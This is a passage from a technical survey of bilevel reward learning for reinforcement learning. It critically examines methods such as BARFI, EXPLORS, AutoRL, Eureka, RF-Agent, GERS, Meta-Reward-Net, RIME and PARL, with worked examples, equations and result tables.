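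Gupta and colleagues list one group of settings for each task, not one for each hint, so their comparison seems stricter in this respect. They still searched over many settings, including the number of policy updates between changes to the reward, and found that the step sizes for the policy and the reward could strongly affect the results. In CartPole, BARFI collected 150 episodes before its first change to the reward. It then ran three new episodes before each further change and made 15 policy updates after that change. The formula for implicit differentiation assumes that the policy has converged, which may not happen in 15 updates. Gupta and colleagues argue that the error stays bounded if the policy ends up close to the optimum.

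The outer loop also needs evaluation rewards to learn from. CartPole provides plenty, because a policy that follows a bad shaping reward drops the pole within about nine steps and gets a low score every time. But designers mostly use shaping where evaluation rewards are rare, and there the outer loop may have no data on whether the shaping reward helps. If every episode earns zero, all policies score the same and the estimated hypergradient is zero.

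Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, deal with this case by adding a bonus for exploration. Their method, EXPLORS, doesn't use a hand-written hint. It trains the policy on

r^E(s, a) + r_φ(s, a) + λ / √N(s)

where N(s) counts visits to states similar to s, plus a constant that limits the size of the bonus at the start. The bonus sends the policy to places it has rarely visited and shrinks as the visits add up. Once the policy has found some evaluation reward, the outer loop can raise r_φ for actions that led to more of it than the policy's average action.

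A theorem in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares the parts of EXPLORS for a simplified learner on a chain of states. The learner starts in the middle, n₁ steps from the only reward, which is at the right-hand end. The n₂ states to the left are a distraction.

| Rewards added to the evaluation reward | Steps needed to learn the best policy | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
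| None | At least 2^(n₁−1) on average | At least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | At least 2^(n₁−1) on average | At least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 640 |
| Both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | At most 32 |

The learned reward alone has the same lower bound as no shaping, because it can't improve until the learner reaches the end of the chain by chance. After the bonus has led the learner there once, the learned reward spreads the information quickly. The chain is idealized, and the size of the advantage depends on the simplified learner. But the reason the learned reward fails without the bonus applies equally to BiPaRS and BARFI. If a misleading hint keeps the policy away from every evaluation reward, the outer loop gets no signal that the hint is misleading.

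### Bad hints and useful constraints

BiPaRS and BARFI treat a hint as bad if following it reduces the evaluation reward. This is reasonable in CartPole, where the evaluation reward measures exactly what the designer wants, but less so when the hint contains something the evaluation reward leaves out.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, for example, the shaping reward rewarded each robot for keeping the average force at its joints below a limit, which earlier researchers had used as a safety constraint. The evaluation reward was the standard one for each task. In Hopper and Walker2d, BiPaRS made the robots use more force, and in Hopper two of its three versions earned far more evaluation reward than the methods that followed the shaping reward. Hu and colleagues count this as successful adaptation and say explicitly that they cared only about the evaluation reward. An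 engineer who needed the limit to protect the motors would consider it a failure.

The HalfCheetah test has the same ambiguity. The standard reward for that task includes a penalty for force, which Gupta and colleagues moved out of the evaluation reward and used as the hint. BARFI could then reduce the penalty's weight.

"Robust to a bad hint" therefore means the policy still earns a high evaluation reward. If the evaluation reward omits something, a stronger outer loop will be better at removing a hint that made up for the omission. A designer who requires a force limit has to include it in the evaluation reward or impose it as a constraint on the inner loop, as Saxena and Aggarwal's method allows.

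## Searching for rewards without gradients

BiPaRS and BARFI differentiate through policy training. An outer loop can avoid derivatives by treating that training as a black box, where a reward goes in and a score comes out. Such a search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a batch of candidate rewards.
2. Train a policy on each candidate.
3. Score each policy with the outer signal.
4. Keep the candidates whose policies scored best, and vary them to produce the next batch.

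The inner loop can use any learner, and the outer signal can be any number that describes a finished policy, such as the share of games it wins. The search can also cross jumps that a hypergradient doesn't capture. In the two-action example without an entropy bonus, a search that starts at η = −0.3 finds the improvement if it happens to try η = 0.2.

However, each score is only a single number, and it takes a training run to compute. A black-box search would need 1,001 training runs per outer step to estimate the hypergradient of a reward with 1,000 parameters by changing one parameter at a time.

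### Counting the training runs

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) searched for rewards with genetic programming, which evolves short computer programs by varying and recombining the best ones. Singh and colleagues had earlier searched for rewards in Hungry-Thirsty by trying every combination of values on a coarse grid. Niekum's evolved rewards beat their best one because the programs weren't restricted to that grid. Giving the programs two or four irrelevant random variables slowed the search only a little. These were early results in one small world.

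Researchers at Google later ran similar searches with neural network policies, under the name AutoRL. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) trained a robot to drive to a goal. The outer signal was whether it arrived, and the learned reward was a weighted sum of six terms, such as the distance to the goal and a penalty for collisions. The policies were trained in a simulated space of 23 by 18 metres. When tested in three much larger buildings, they were 26% more successful than the comparison methods. This improvement can't all be attributed to the reward search, because Chiang and colleagues also searched for the best network sizes. In that second search, they scored the policies by the learned reward instead of by arrivals.

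In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) applied AutoRL to four simulated robot tasks. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and used a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next reward weights. With SAC, a learner that reuses its old data, each agent trained for 2 million steps, so one search could take 2 billion steps. Running 100 agents in parallel reduced the wait to that of about ten ordinary runs, but not the computation.

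AutoRL used up to 2,000 times as much experience as LIRPG, which learned its reward within a single run of a million steps on similar robots. The comparison is rough because the learners and tasks differed. LIRPG's hypergradient also measures how the reward affects performance after only one policy update, while AutoRL scores each policy after it has finished training.

A search this large could find a good agent by luck. Faust and colleagues controlled for this with a second search that had the same training budget but kept the reward fixed and tuned settings such as the learning rate. With SAC, the reward search did better on all four tasks. The gain was fairly small on the simpler tasks but reached 489% on Humanoid, the most complex. With PPO, the reward search did better on only two tasks.

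The choice of outer signal also changed the behaviour. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the policy selected for the standard benchmark score kept jumping and falling over. The policy selected for height rose steadily, though only to just above kneeling height.

### Evolving rewards during training

An outer loop can save computation by changing the rewards while the agents are still learning. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) did this for Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III, where two teams try to take each other's flags. Agents that learned only from winning and losing made no progress, since a five-minute game contains thousands of actions and only one result.

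Jaderberg and colleagues gave each of 30 agents its own reward, defined by weights on 13 game events such as picking up a flag, and trained each agent on its reward with reinforcement learning. The outer loop replaced agents that won too rarely with altered copies of better ones, so trying new reward weights didn't require training an agent from scratch.

Early in training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag had a large weight. As the agents improved, that weight shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag doubled. On maps new to both sides, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. Agents with a hand-tuned shaping reward levelled off below the skill of strong humans, but they trained by playing against themselves instead of in a population, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the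 evolved rewards.

Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that this outer loop is greedy. It may discard a reward that lowers an agent's performance at first, even if that reward would raise it later. Unrolling over a short window has the same weakness.

### Eureka: a language model writes the reward

AutoRL and the Quake agents adjusted numbers in a reward template that people had written. A program can express many more rewards, but gradients can't guide a search over program structures. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* explains this for update rules. Language models made this kind of search more practical because they can propose plausible programs.

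In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write reward functions in Python. They gave it a description of the task and the simulator's source code without the reward, and it wrote 16 candidates. They trained a policy with PPO on each one that ran, and kept the reward whose policy did best on the task score F. They then gave GPT-4 that reward and a report on its training, and it wrote 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and they ran five searches per task, for up to 400 training runs per task and 11,600 across all 29 tasks.

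F was often a poor reward to train on because on 20 of the tasks it recorded only success or failure, but the outer loop needed it only to compare finished policies. The training report, called *reward reflection*, also listed the value of each term in the reward at several points during training, to help GPT-4 identify which part of the reward needed changing. When GPT-4 received only F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

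Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Their detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 83% of the tasks (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other). The human rewards had an advantage in the comparison because the learner's settings suited them. Eureka also had one, because its search selected rewards by the same score used for the comparison, while the human rewards were left as the benchmarks supplied them.

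Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the ones human experts wrote. A few correlated negatively and still trained much better policies. Ma and colleagues would have discarded those few if they had judged rewards by their agreement with the experts' rewards.

F can also leave out things that people care about. In one test, a person's written comments on a running humanoid replaced the automatic report. The resulting robot ran a bit slower, but a large majority of 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

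### Better search or a better language model

Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the round before, so it can drop a promising idea too early. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward in a tree with its training results. It chooses which branch to extend by combining the branch's scores, a preference for less explored branches, and the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. The model then changes the reward's structure or weights, borrows terms from other successful rewards, or writes a deliberately different reward.

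Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and an automated version of REvolve. REvolve recombines rewards from a population and was designed to use human feedback. Each method could try 80 rewards per task. Results in the table are scaled so that training directly on the task score gives 0 and training on the human-written reward gives 1.

| Method and language model | Average over seven tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
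|---|---|---|
| Eureka, GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve, GPT-4o | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The last column is recalculated from the published task scores without the task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. On that task, the human reward scored only 0.11, barely above the 0.04 from training on the task score. RF-Agent's 0.79 therefore counts as almost 11 on the normalized scale and dominates the average. Without that task, RF-Agent still leads, but it beats Eureka by 0.42 with the smaller model and only 0.15 with the larger one. Careful search may matter less as language models improve, and both models date from 2024.

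The methods differed more on harder tasks. With GPT-4o mini and 512 rewards per task, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half of the human reward's performance on several two-handed tasks with small objects, such as stacking blocks, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human reward. Eureka's earlier success against human rewards may therefore have depended partly on GPT-4.

RF-Agent's main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it doesn't reduce the number of training runs. *EvoNav* (2026), a system that evolves reward code for robot navigation, uses correlation scores to guide its first stage and trains policies only in two later stages. This should take less compute, but a test without training can reject a reward that would have produced a good policy.

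The search can also use expert demonstrations to score reward functions. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), a language model combines pairs of reward functions for imitation learning. The search trains a policy on each new function and keeps the functions whose policies come closest to the demonstrations in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

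It is unclear how much evolutionary search contributes. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 rewards worked better than 32 first attempts. But *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent attempts can often match evolutionary search using a fraction of the tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. For reward design, it may be fairer to compare methods by the number of candidates, because each candidate needs a training run that can take far more compute than generating the text.

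### GERS: scores from hidden environments

Eureka and RF-Agent score each policy in the same simulated task used to train it, so they may select a reward that works only under those conditions. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GERS, a method that uses separate environments for training and scoring.

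A black-box search needs only a score for each trained policy. For example, a security firm might train an agent to find weaknesses in computer networks. The firm can record everything in its own test network, but a client may be willing to return only a score from a replica of its live network. Without the trajectories behind that score, the firm can't compute ∂F/∂θ, which it would need for a hypergradient.

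Usaratniwart and colleagues tested GERS on four simulated bodies, with three sets of environments:

- The *training* set was a single environment with standard physics, which the inner loop could observe fully.
- The *validation* set had 25 environments with altered physics. In most tasks, the torso's mass and the floor's friction varied between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The outer loop received only the average score.
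- The *test* set had 100 more environments from the same range, which neither loop used.

The learned reward was

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ · x(s, a)

where r is the original reward and x(s, a) lists the normalized state and action variables. Each weight in φ could range from −5 to 5. The outer loop used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best.

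PPO first trained a policy for 30 million steps on the original reward. In each of up to 100 generations, 60 copies of the current policy then each trained on a different reward for 81,920 steps. Every copy played 100 validation episodes, and the one with the highest average became the starting policy for the next generation. A full search took 6,000 short training runs, or 492 million steps, and 600,000 validation episodes, which would be a heavy burden on a client.

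The table shows the average and standard deviation of test scores over five trials. PPO is the policy from before the search. *Domain randomization* means ordinary training on the training and validation environments together, which requires the trajectories that GERS doesn't have access to.

| | PPO | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
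| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than PPO on every task and was roughly level with domain randomization. None of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. The lowest p-value for GERS against PPO was 0.0079, on InvertedPendulum and Hopper. This is the lowest value the test can give with five trials per method, and it means every GERS trial beat every PPO trial, so the evidence on those two tasks is stronger than the lack of significance implies.

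It is less clear that the learned rewards caused the improvement. Choosing the best of 60 policies in every generation could raise the scores even if all 60 had trained on the original reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a test with a fixed reward, similar in purpose to the control that Faust and colleagues used. The final policy also trained on a series of rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the last reward would work for a new policy.

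CMA-ES didn't converge either. Usaratniwart and colleagues think 81,920 steps were too few for the policies to adapt to their rewards, which made the rankings unreliable. Longer runs would require more compute and might overfit the policies to the training environment. Domain randomization used 50 million steps, about a tenth as many as GERS, so it is the more efficient choice if the trajectories are available.

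The separate validation set gives the outer loop information that the inner loop doesn't have. If the outer loop scored policies only under standard physics, it would not select for the ability to cope with a slippery floor. A separate test set is needed because luck can inflate the highest validation score. Among 60 equally good policies with noisy scores, the highest score overstates its policy's true value by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. In GERS, test scores rose together with validation scores, which suggests that the search hadn't merely fitted the 25 validation environments. Performance usually held up when one physical quantity went beyond the range used for validation, but it dropped sharply when both went far beyond it.

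Validation and test scores both use the original reward, so good test results can't reveal a fault in it. A longer search has more chances to find a policy that exploits such a fault.

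## Human preferences as the outer signal

GERS needs only one score for each trained policy. When nobody has a formula for that score, the outer loop can learn from preference labels instead, but these are scarce because each one takes a person's time.

Two methods use human preference labels in the outer loop. Meta-Reward-Net tests the learner's Q-function against them, and PARL, by Chakraborty and colleagues, collects them on the trained policy's behaviour.

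### PEBBLE, the method to beat

Meta-Reward-Net builds on PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021. PARL's experiments also use PEBBLE as the main comparison. PEBBLE trains simulated robots from comparisons between *segments*, short stretches of behaviour of equal length. It first lets the robot explore without labels, rewarding it for reaching states far from those already visited, so that the judge has varied behaviour to compare. It then alternates between fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to the labels and training the policy on that reward.

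PEBBLE trains its policy with SAC, which stores past transitions in a *replay buffer*. Whenever the reward function changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored transition. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this stabilizes learning, since the buffer would otherwise contain rewards from many outdated versions of the reward function.

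SURF, an extension of PEBBLE, aims to learn more from each label. It uses the learned reward to guess labels for pairs that nobody has judged, and creates extra training examples by altering existing segments. Both methods evaluate the reward only by how well it predicts labels, not by how the learner behaves when trained on it.

### Meta-Reward-Net: testing the Q-function on the labels

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, added such a check. SAC trains a network Q_w, with weights w, to estimate the return of each action, and a policy that favours actions with high estimates. The estimates improve as the learner reduces the squared error

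J_Q(w, φ) = E[ ( Q_w(s_t, a_t) − r_φ(s_t, a_t) − γ V(s_{t+1}) )² ]

where V is the estimated value of the next state, including SAC's entropy bonus. The average is over a batch of transitions from the replay buffer. Each bilevel update has five steps:

1. Make a copy of the Q-function and train it for one step on the current reward: ŵ = w − α ∇_w J_Q(w, φ).
2. Use the copy to predict the judge's choice between segments σ⁰ and σ¹, from the first state and action of each: P(σ⁰ preferred to σ¹) = exp Q_ŵ(s⁰₀, a⁰₀) / ( exp Q_ŵ(s⁰₀, a⁰₀) + exp Q_ŵ(s¹₀, a¹₀) ).
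3. Compare the predictions with the labels: L_meta = −E[ y₀ log P(σ⁰ preferred to σ¹) + y₁ log P(σ¹ preferred to σ⁰) ]. Here y₀ = 1 and y₁ = 0 if the judge preferred σ⁰, and the other way round if the judge preferred σ¹. Both are 0.5 for a tie.
4. Change the reward to reduce this loss: φ ← φ − β ∇_φ L_meta.
5. Discard the copy, recalculate the batch's rewards with the new φ, and update the real Q-function and the policy.

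Step 4 is cheap. The reward enters the trial update as a simple addition, so for one transition the hypergradient is

∇_φ L_meta = 2α [ (∇_ŵ L_meta)ᵀ ∇_w Q_w(s_t, a_t) ] ∇_φ r_φ(s_t, a_t)

and contains no second derivatives. The number in square brackets measures how raising the Q-value of that transition would affect the loss on the labels. If raising it would help the copy predict the judge's choices, the outer loop raises the transition's reward. Liu and colleagues call this an implicit derivative, but in the terms used here it is unrolling through a single update, as in LIRPG.

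Liu and colleagues also train the reward with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which compares the summed rewards of the two segments with the label. They consider both losses necessary. The ordinary loss keeps the reward consistent with the judge's choices, and L_meta makes it useful to the current Q-function.

In the two-action example, suppose a judge always prefers A to B, and the learned reward has reached 3 for A and 0 for B while both Q-values are still zero. The reward already gives the label a probability of 95%, so the ordinary loss raises A's reward with a gradient of only 0.047. A trial update with α = 0.1 raises A's Q-value to 0.6, which gives the label a probability of only 65%, and L_meta raises A's reward with a larger gradient of 0.071. That gradient falls to 0.009 once A's Q-value has also reached 3. L_meta therefore exaggerates the reward while the Q-function lags behind,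 which makes the Q-function catch up faster.

Each update carries value back only one step, so a single trial update can't capture how reward later in a segment affects the Q-value at its start. If the Q-function were a table, L_meta would change the reward only for the first state and action of each labelled segment. A neural network spreads the effect to similar states, so the method depends on how the network generalizes.

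Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest squared hypergradient over T updates shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. This guarantees very little. The theorem sets the inner step size α proportional to 1/T, and the hypergradient is proportional to α, so as long as the networks' derivatives stay bounded, the squared hypergradient shrinks like 1/T² even if the outer loop never improves the reward.

### Results with few labels

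Liu and colleagues tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark and three simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. A script supplied the labels by comparing the true returns of the two segments, so the labels contained no mistakes. The number of labels depended on the task:

| Labels | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 100 | Walker, Cheetah, Button Press, Window Open |
| 700 | Quadruped |
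| 1,000 | Door Open, Drawer Open |
| 4,000 | Sweep Into |
| 10,000 | Hammer |

Meta-Reward-Net outperformed PEBBLE, SURF and Preference PPO over ten runs per task. Preference PPO, an older method that doesn't reuse its data, failed on most of the robot-arm tasks. None of the four matched SAC trained on the true reward.

Meta-Reward-Net is essentially PEBBLE with L_meta added, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the outer loop fairly well. But Liu and colleagues tuned the frequency of the bilevel update for each task, with values from 1,000 to 10,000, while they left PEBBLE and SURF at their published settings.

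Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Walker and Door Open with 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, using five runs each. The advantage was largest when labels were scarce and shrank as their number grew. The outer loop seems to help the learner use a small set of labels, but it may not be needed on these tasks when thousands are available.

Liu and colleagues explain the improvement by a more accurate Q-function. They measured the mean squared error of the learned Q-values against the true ones on ten trajectories, and reported the average and standard deviation over ten runs:

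| | Walker | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| SURF | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.32 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| SAC on the true reward | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.01 |

The differences favor Meta-Reward-Net but are small relative to the spread between runs. Its lead over PEBBLE is about 1.4 standard errors on Walker and 1.6 on Door Open, and chance could produce gaps of that size. The measure also depends on the scale of the learned reward, which the labels don't determine, since a judge who never makes mistakes gives the same labels if every true reward doubles. The training curves provide stronger evidence that the method works than this table provides for the stated reason it works.

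### What "performance" means in Meta-Reward-Net

Liu and colleagues say that the outer loop improves the performance of the Q-function, by which they mean its agreement with the labels. The basic bilevel problem instead scores the return or behaviour of the trained policy. Computing L_meta does not involve running the new policy, so a Q-function could fail in the same way as the b-first reward, predicting most comparisons correctly and still leading to a poor policy.

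The same labels also enter both losses. Bilevel methods in supervised learning often train on one part of the data and use another for the outer loss to detect overfitting. Meta-Reward-Net adapts an idea from image classification, in which a teacher model labels new images for a student and is updated based on the student's performance on images with known labels. Likewise, its Q-function trains on transitions that no judge has labelled. But the reward it trains on has already been fitted to the labels that L_meta uses as a test. If the reward has memorized a mistaken label, the Q-function can inherit the mistake and achieve a low L_meta by reproducing it. Holding back 20 of 100 labels would give a more independent test, but it would leave fewer labels for fitting the reward, just when they are most valuable.

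Another difference is that a label concerns only what happens during the segment, while a Q-value also includes the discounted reward after the segment ends. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the Q-value at the start of a 50-step segment is 100, and the segment contributes only 39.5 of it.

Suppose one robot stumbles through a 50-step segment, earning 0.6 per step, and then walks normally and earns 1 per step. Another walks well through its segment, earning 0.9 per step, but falls just after the segment ends. The judge sees totals of 30 and 45 and correctly prefers the second segment. If the current policy would behave the same way from each starting point, the true Q-values are about 84 and 36, so a perfectly accurate Q-function would predict the opposite label. L_meta would then be large, and minimizing it would change the reward to make the Q-function less accurate.

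Another mismatch arises within the segment. The Q-value is the expected return if the current policy takes every action after the first, but the judge saw actions an older policy took. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the method can't tell good actions from bad ones within a trajectory.

These mismatches may matter little in tasks such as Walker, where a robot that is walking well usually continues to walk well. They matter more when a segment ends just before an important consequence. Subtracting the discounted value of the segment's last state from the Q-value would remove most of the reward that the judge never saw.

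### When some labels are wrong

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the labels. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested preference methods, including Meta-Reward-Net, with a scripted judge that reversed its labels with a fixed probability. They cite earlier work in which only 10% wrong labels sharply reduced performance, and they report that their own method, RIME, clearly outperformed the existing ones on six tasks with noisy labels. So although Meta-Reward-Net led when the labels were perfect, it fell behind a method designed for noise when some were wrong.

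RIME filters the labels before fitting the reward. It scores each label by how strongly it contradicts the reward's prediction. For a clear preference, the score is −log of the probability the reward gave the judge's choice, so a probability of 5% gives a score of 3.0. RIME sets aside labels that score above a moving threshold and reverses those that score above a higher, fixed one. The moving threshold is higher early in training and when the scores vary widely, because a change in the robot's behaviour can make correct labels look surprising.

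This kind of filter can help with mistaken labels, but it could also discard the labels that reveal a fault in the reward. When a policy finds behaviour that the reward scores too highly, a careful judge's labels will contradict the reward's confident predictions, and RIME can't distinguish those labels from careless ones by the size of the disagreement alone. A related risk is that early filtering errors build up. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by first training the reward to imitate the exploration bonus, so that it doesn't start from random weights.

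### PARL: labels on the policy's own behaviour

Meta-Reward-Net treats its labelled segments as a fixed data set. Early comparisons may all show a robot falling over in different ways, and these give little information about how to rank two fast runs. PEBBLE deals with this by collecting new labels as the policy changes, but it refits the reward as if the segments didn't depend on the reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues include that dependence in the objective. The outer loop maximizes

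F(φ, θ*(φ)) = E[ y log P_φ(τ₀ preferred to τ₁) + (1 − y) log P_φ(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) ]

where y is 1 if the judge prefers τ₀ and 0 otherwise, and P_φ is the Bradley-Terry prediction from the learned reward. The average is over trajectories τ₀ and τ₁ from the trained policy π_θ*(φ).

Writing f for the expression inside the brackets, the hypergradient has two terms:

dF/dφ = E[ ∇_φ f ] + E[ f · ( ∇_φ log ρ(τ₀) + ∇_φ log ρ(τ₁) ) ]

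Here ρ(τ) is the probability that the trained policy produces the trajectory τ. The first term is the gradient of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit on the latest comparisons. The second, the *data-shift term*, shows how a change in the reward would change the comparisons themselves. The physics of the environment doesn't depend on the reward, and neither does the judge's opinion of a given pair, so ∇_φ log ρ(τ) reduces to a sum over the policy's choices:

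∇_φ log ρ(τ) = Σ_t ∇_φ log π_θ*(φ)(a_t | s_t)

PARL computes this sum by implicit differentiation. Its algorithm, A-PARL, repeats three steps:

1. Update the policy K times by policy gradient on the current reward.
2. Treat the result as the best policy for that reward, and use its trajectories and the judge's labels to estimate both terms.
3. Move φ in the direction of the hypergradient.

The data-shift term can protect against a policy that exploits a faulty reward. Suppose the policy finds a trick that the reward greatly overrates, so that the reward gives the judge's choices a probability of only 5%. Then f is about −3 on those pairs, compared with −0.69 at 50%. The data-shift term favours rewards that would make the policy use the trick less often, while the first term lowers the trick's reward directly.

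### The convergence rate and the experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the squared hypergradient, averaged over T outer updates, falls in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes exact values for all the averages and derivatives, so the result measures the number of outer updates needed, not the number of samples, although they call it a sample complexity. It also doesn't bound the number of labels needed, and labels are the scarcest resource. The proof requires the inner loop to grow by one policy update at each outer update, so 1,000 outer updates require about 500,000 policy updates.

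The theorem assumes that the policy's return satisfies the PL condition, has a single best θ, and has a Hessian whose eigenvalues all stay away from zero. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that common softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into probabilities, can meet these conditions. Shen and colleagues are less confident about the PL condition. They point out that the constant in the known inequality for softmax policies can change with the policy, and that a bilevel algorithm may not keep it above a fixed level. The Hessian condition fails for the simplest softmax policy, which stores a separate score for every action in every state. Adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the return is flat in that direction and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

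The experiments used Walker, Door Open and Button Press, three of the tasks from the Meta-Reward-Net tests. The preferences again came from a script that used the true reward and could imitate human faults, such as choosing at random or giving too much weight to the end of a segment. Over five runs, A-PARL performed nearly as well as a learner trained on the true reward, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples than the earlier methods. They also looked at the behaviour itself to check that the policy wasn't merely exploiting the learned reward. After 500,000 steps on Door Open, A-PARL's robot arm opened the door while PEBBLE's got stuck.

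It is hard to credit the data-shift term with this improvement, because Chakraborty and colleagues compared their algorithm with PEBBLE and SURF but not with the same program without that term. They also limited SURF's extra training examples and guessed labels to keep the comparison fair, and say that using more of them could improve SURF significantly. In addition, the experiments used first-order approximations of the hypergradient, which simplify the algorithm in the theorem.

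The A-PARL paper also does not compare its method with Meta-Reward-Net, although both were tested on three of the same tasks and against two of the same baselines. It remains unclear which method makes better use of a given number of labels. Both papers claim to be the first to apply bilevel optimization to learning from preferences.

### An incentive to make comparisons easy

The outer objective in PARL rewards accurate predictions of the judge's choices. A learned reward can achieve this by predicting the choices better or by training a policy whose trajectories are easier to compare. The data-shift term makes the second possible because it favours rewards that lead to pairs with a high f.

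In the two-action example, let the judge always prefer A to B, and let the inner loop use an entropy weight of 1, so that the policy picks A with probability sigmoid(η). PARL draws two actions from this policy. If they differ, f is log sigmoid(η), which approaches its maximum of zero as η grows. If they are the same, their learned rewards are equal and the prediction is 50%, so f is log 0.5, or −0.693, whatever the judge says. Averaging over the pairs gives the following scores:

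| Learned reward for A (η) | How often the policy picks A | Outer objective F |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Less than 0.01% | −0.694 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.693 |
| 1.2 | 77% | −0.540 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.635 |
| 10 | More than 99.99% | −0.693 |

F peaks at about η = 1.2, where the policy still picks the worse action nearly a quarter of the time. Raising η further improves the policy but lowers F, because two good actions are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. F is practically the same for a policy that almost always picks A as for one that almost never does.

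The hypergradient at η = 3 shows why. The fitting term is +0.004, which on its own would raise η slightly. The data-shift term is −0.053, which outweighs it, so the outer loop lowers η and makes the policy worse. Without the data-shift term, the outer loop would keep raising η, and the policy would approach the best one. Chakraborty and colleagues call the objective that ignores the shift incorrect. It does mismeasure how well the reward predicts labels on the policy's own behaviour, but in this example it leads to the better policy.

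Chakraborty and colleagues don't discuss this incentive. Their general objective includes an optional term that depends only on the reward's parameters and could limit its size. Such a limit would keep η low and wouldn't remove the incentive.

The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a good policy need not produce ties. Two successful attempts to open a door are never identical, so a judge can still rank them. A-PARL's high true returns also suggest that the effect was not severe in the three tasks tested, although the approximations may have weakened the data-shift term. The incentive should be strongest when the policy is so consistent that its attempts barely differ, or when judges agree about bad behaviour but not about good behaviour.

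An outer loop can avoid this by measuring how often the judge prefers the policy's behaviour, rather than how predictable the judge is. Suppose the judge prefers A and compares each of the policy's actions with one from a fixed policy that picks A half the time and B otherwise. If ties count as half a win, a policy that always picks B wins 25% of comparisons and one that always picks A wins 75%. This score rises steadily as the policy improves.

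PARL's general framework allows an outer objective of this kind because the designer can supply any score for the policy's trajectories. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, a robot arm learns to carry parts to a workbench while the designer chooses the bench's position to minimize the arm's energy use. In that example, the outer loop scores the behaviour directly, and predictability has no value in itself. The incentive for predictability comes from the version for human preferences, where the learned reward both trains the policy and predicts the labels.

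### Penalty methods with preference labels

The penalty method of Shen and colleagues applies to the same problem without PARL's second derivatives. They describe the problem as a game in which a leader designs the reward and a follower adopts the best policy for it. The leader wants the follower to behave as people prefer, and their simulations include learning from human feedback.

Their value penalty, with weight λ, can be combined with PARL's outer objective. The policy then follows the gradient ∇_θ F + λ ∇_θ J, where J is its return under the learned reward. The second term is ordinary training on the learned reward. The first term is also a policy gradient, but with f as a reward for producing pairs that the learned reward can rank. The data-shift term, which is inside an inverse Hessian in PARL, becomes an explicit part of the policy's training.

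At η = 3 in the example, the best policy for the learned reward picks A 95.3% of the time. Adding F with λ = 10 lowers this to 94.7%, because more varied pairs are easier to predict. The penalty then changes η by −λ times the gap between these two probabilities, or −0.055, which is close to the exact data-shift term of −0.053. The penalty method therefore approximates the same objective with less computation, and it creates the same incentive.

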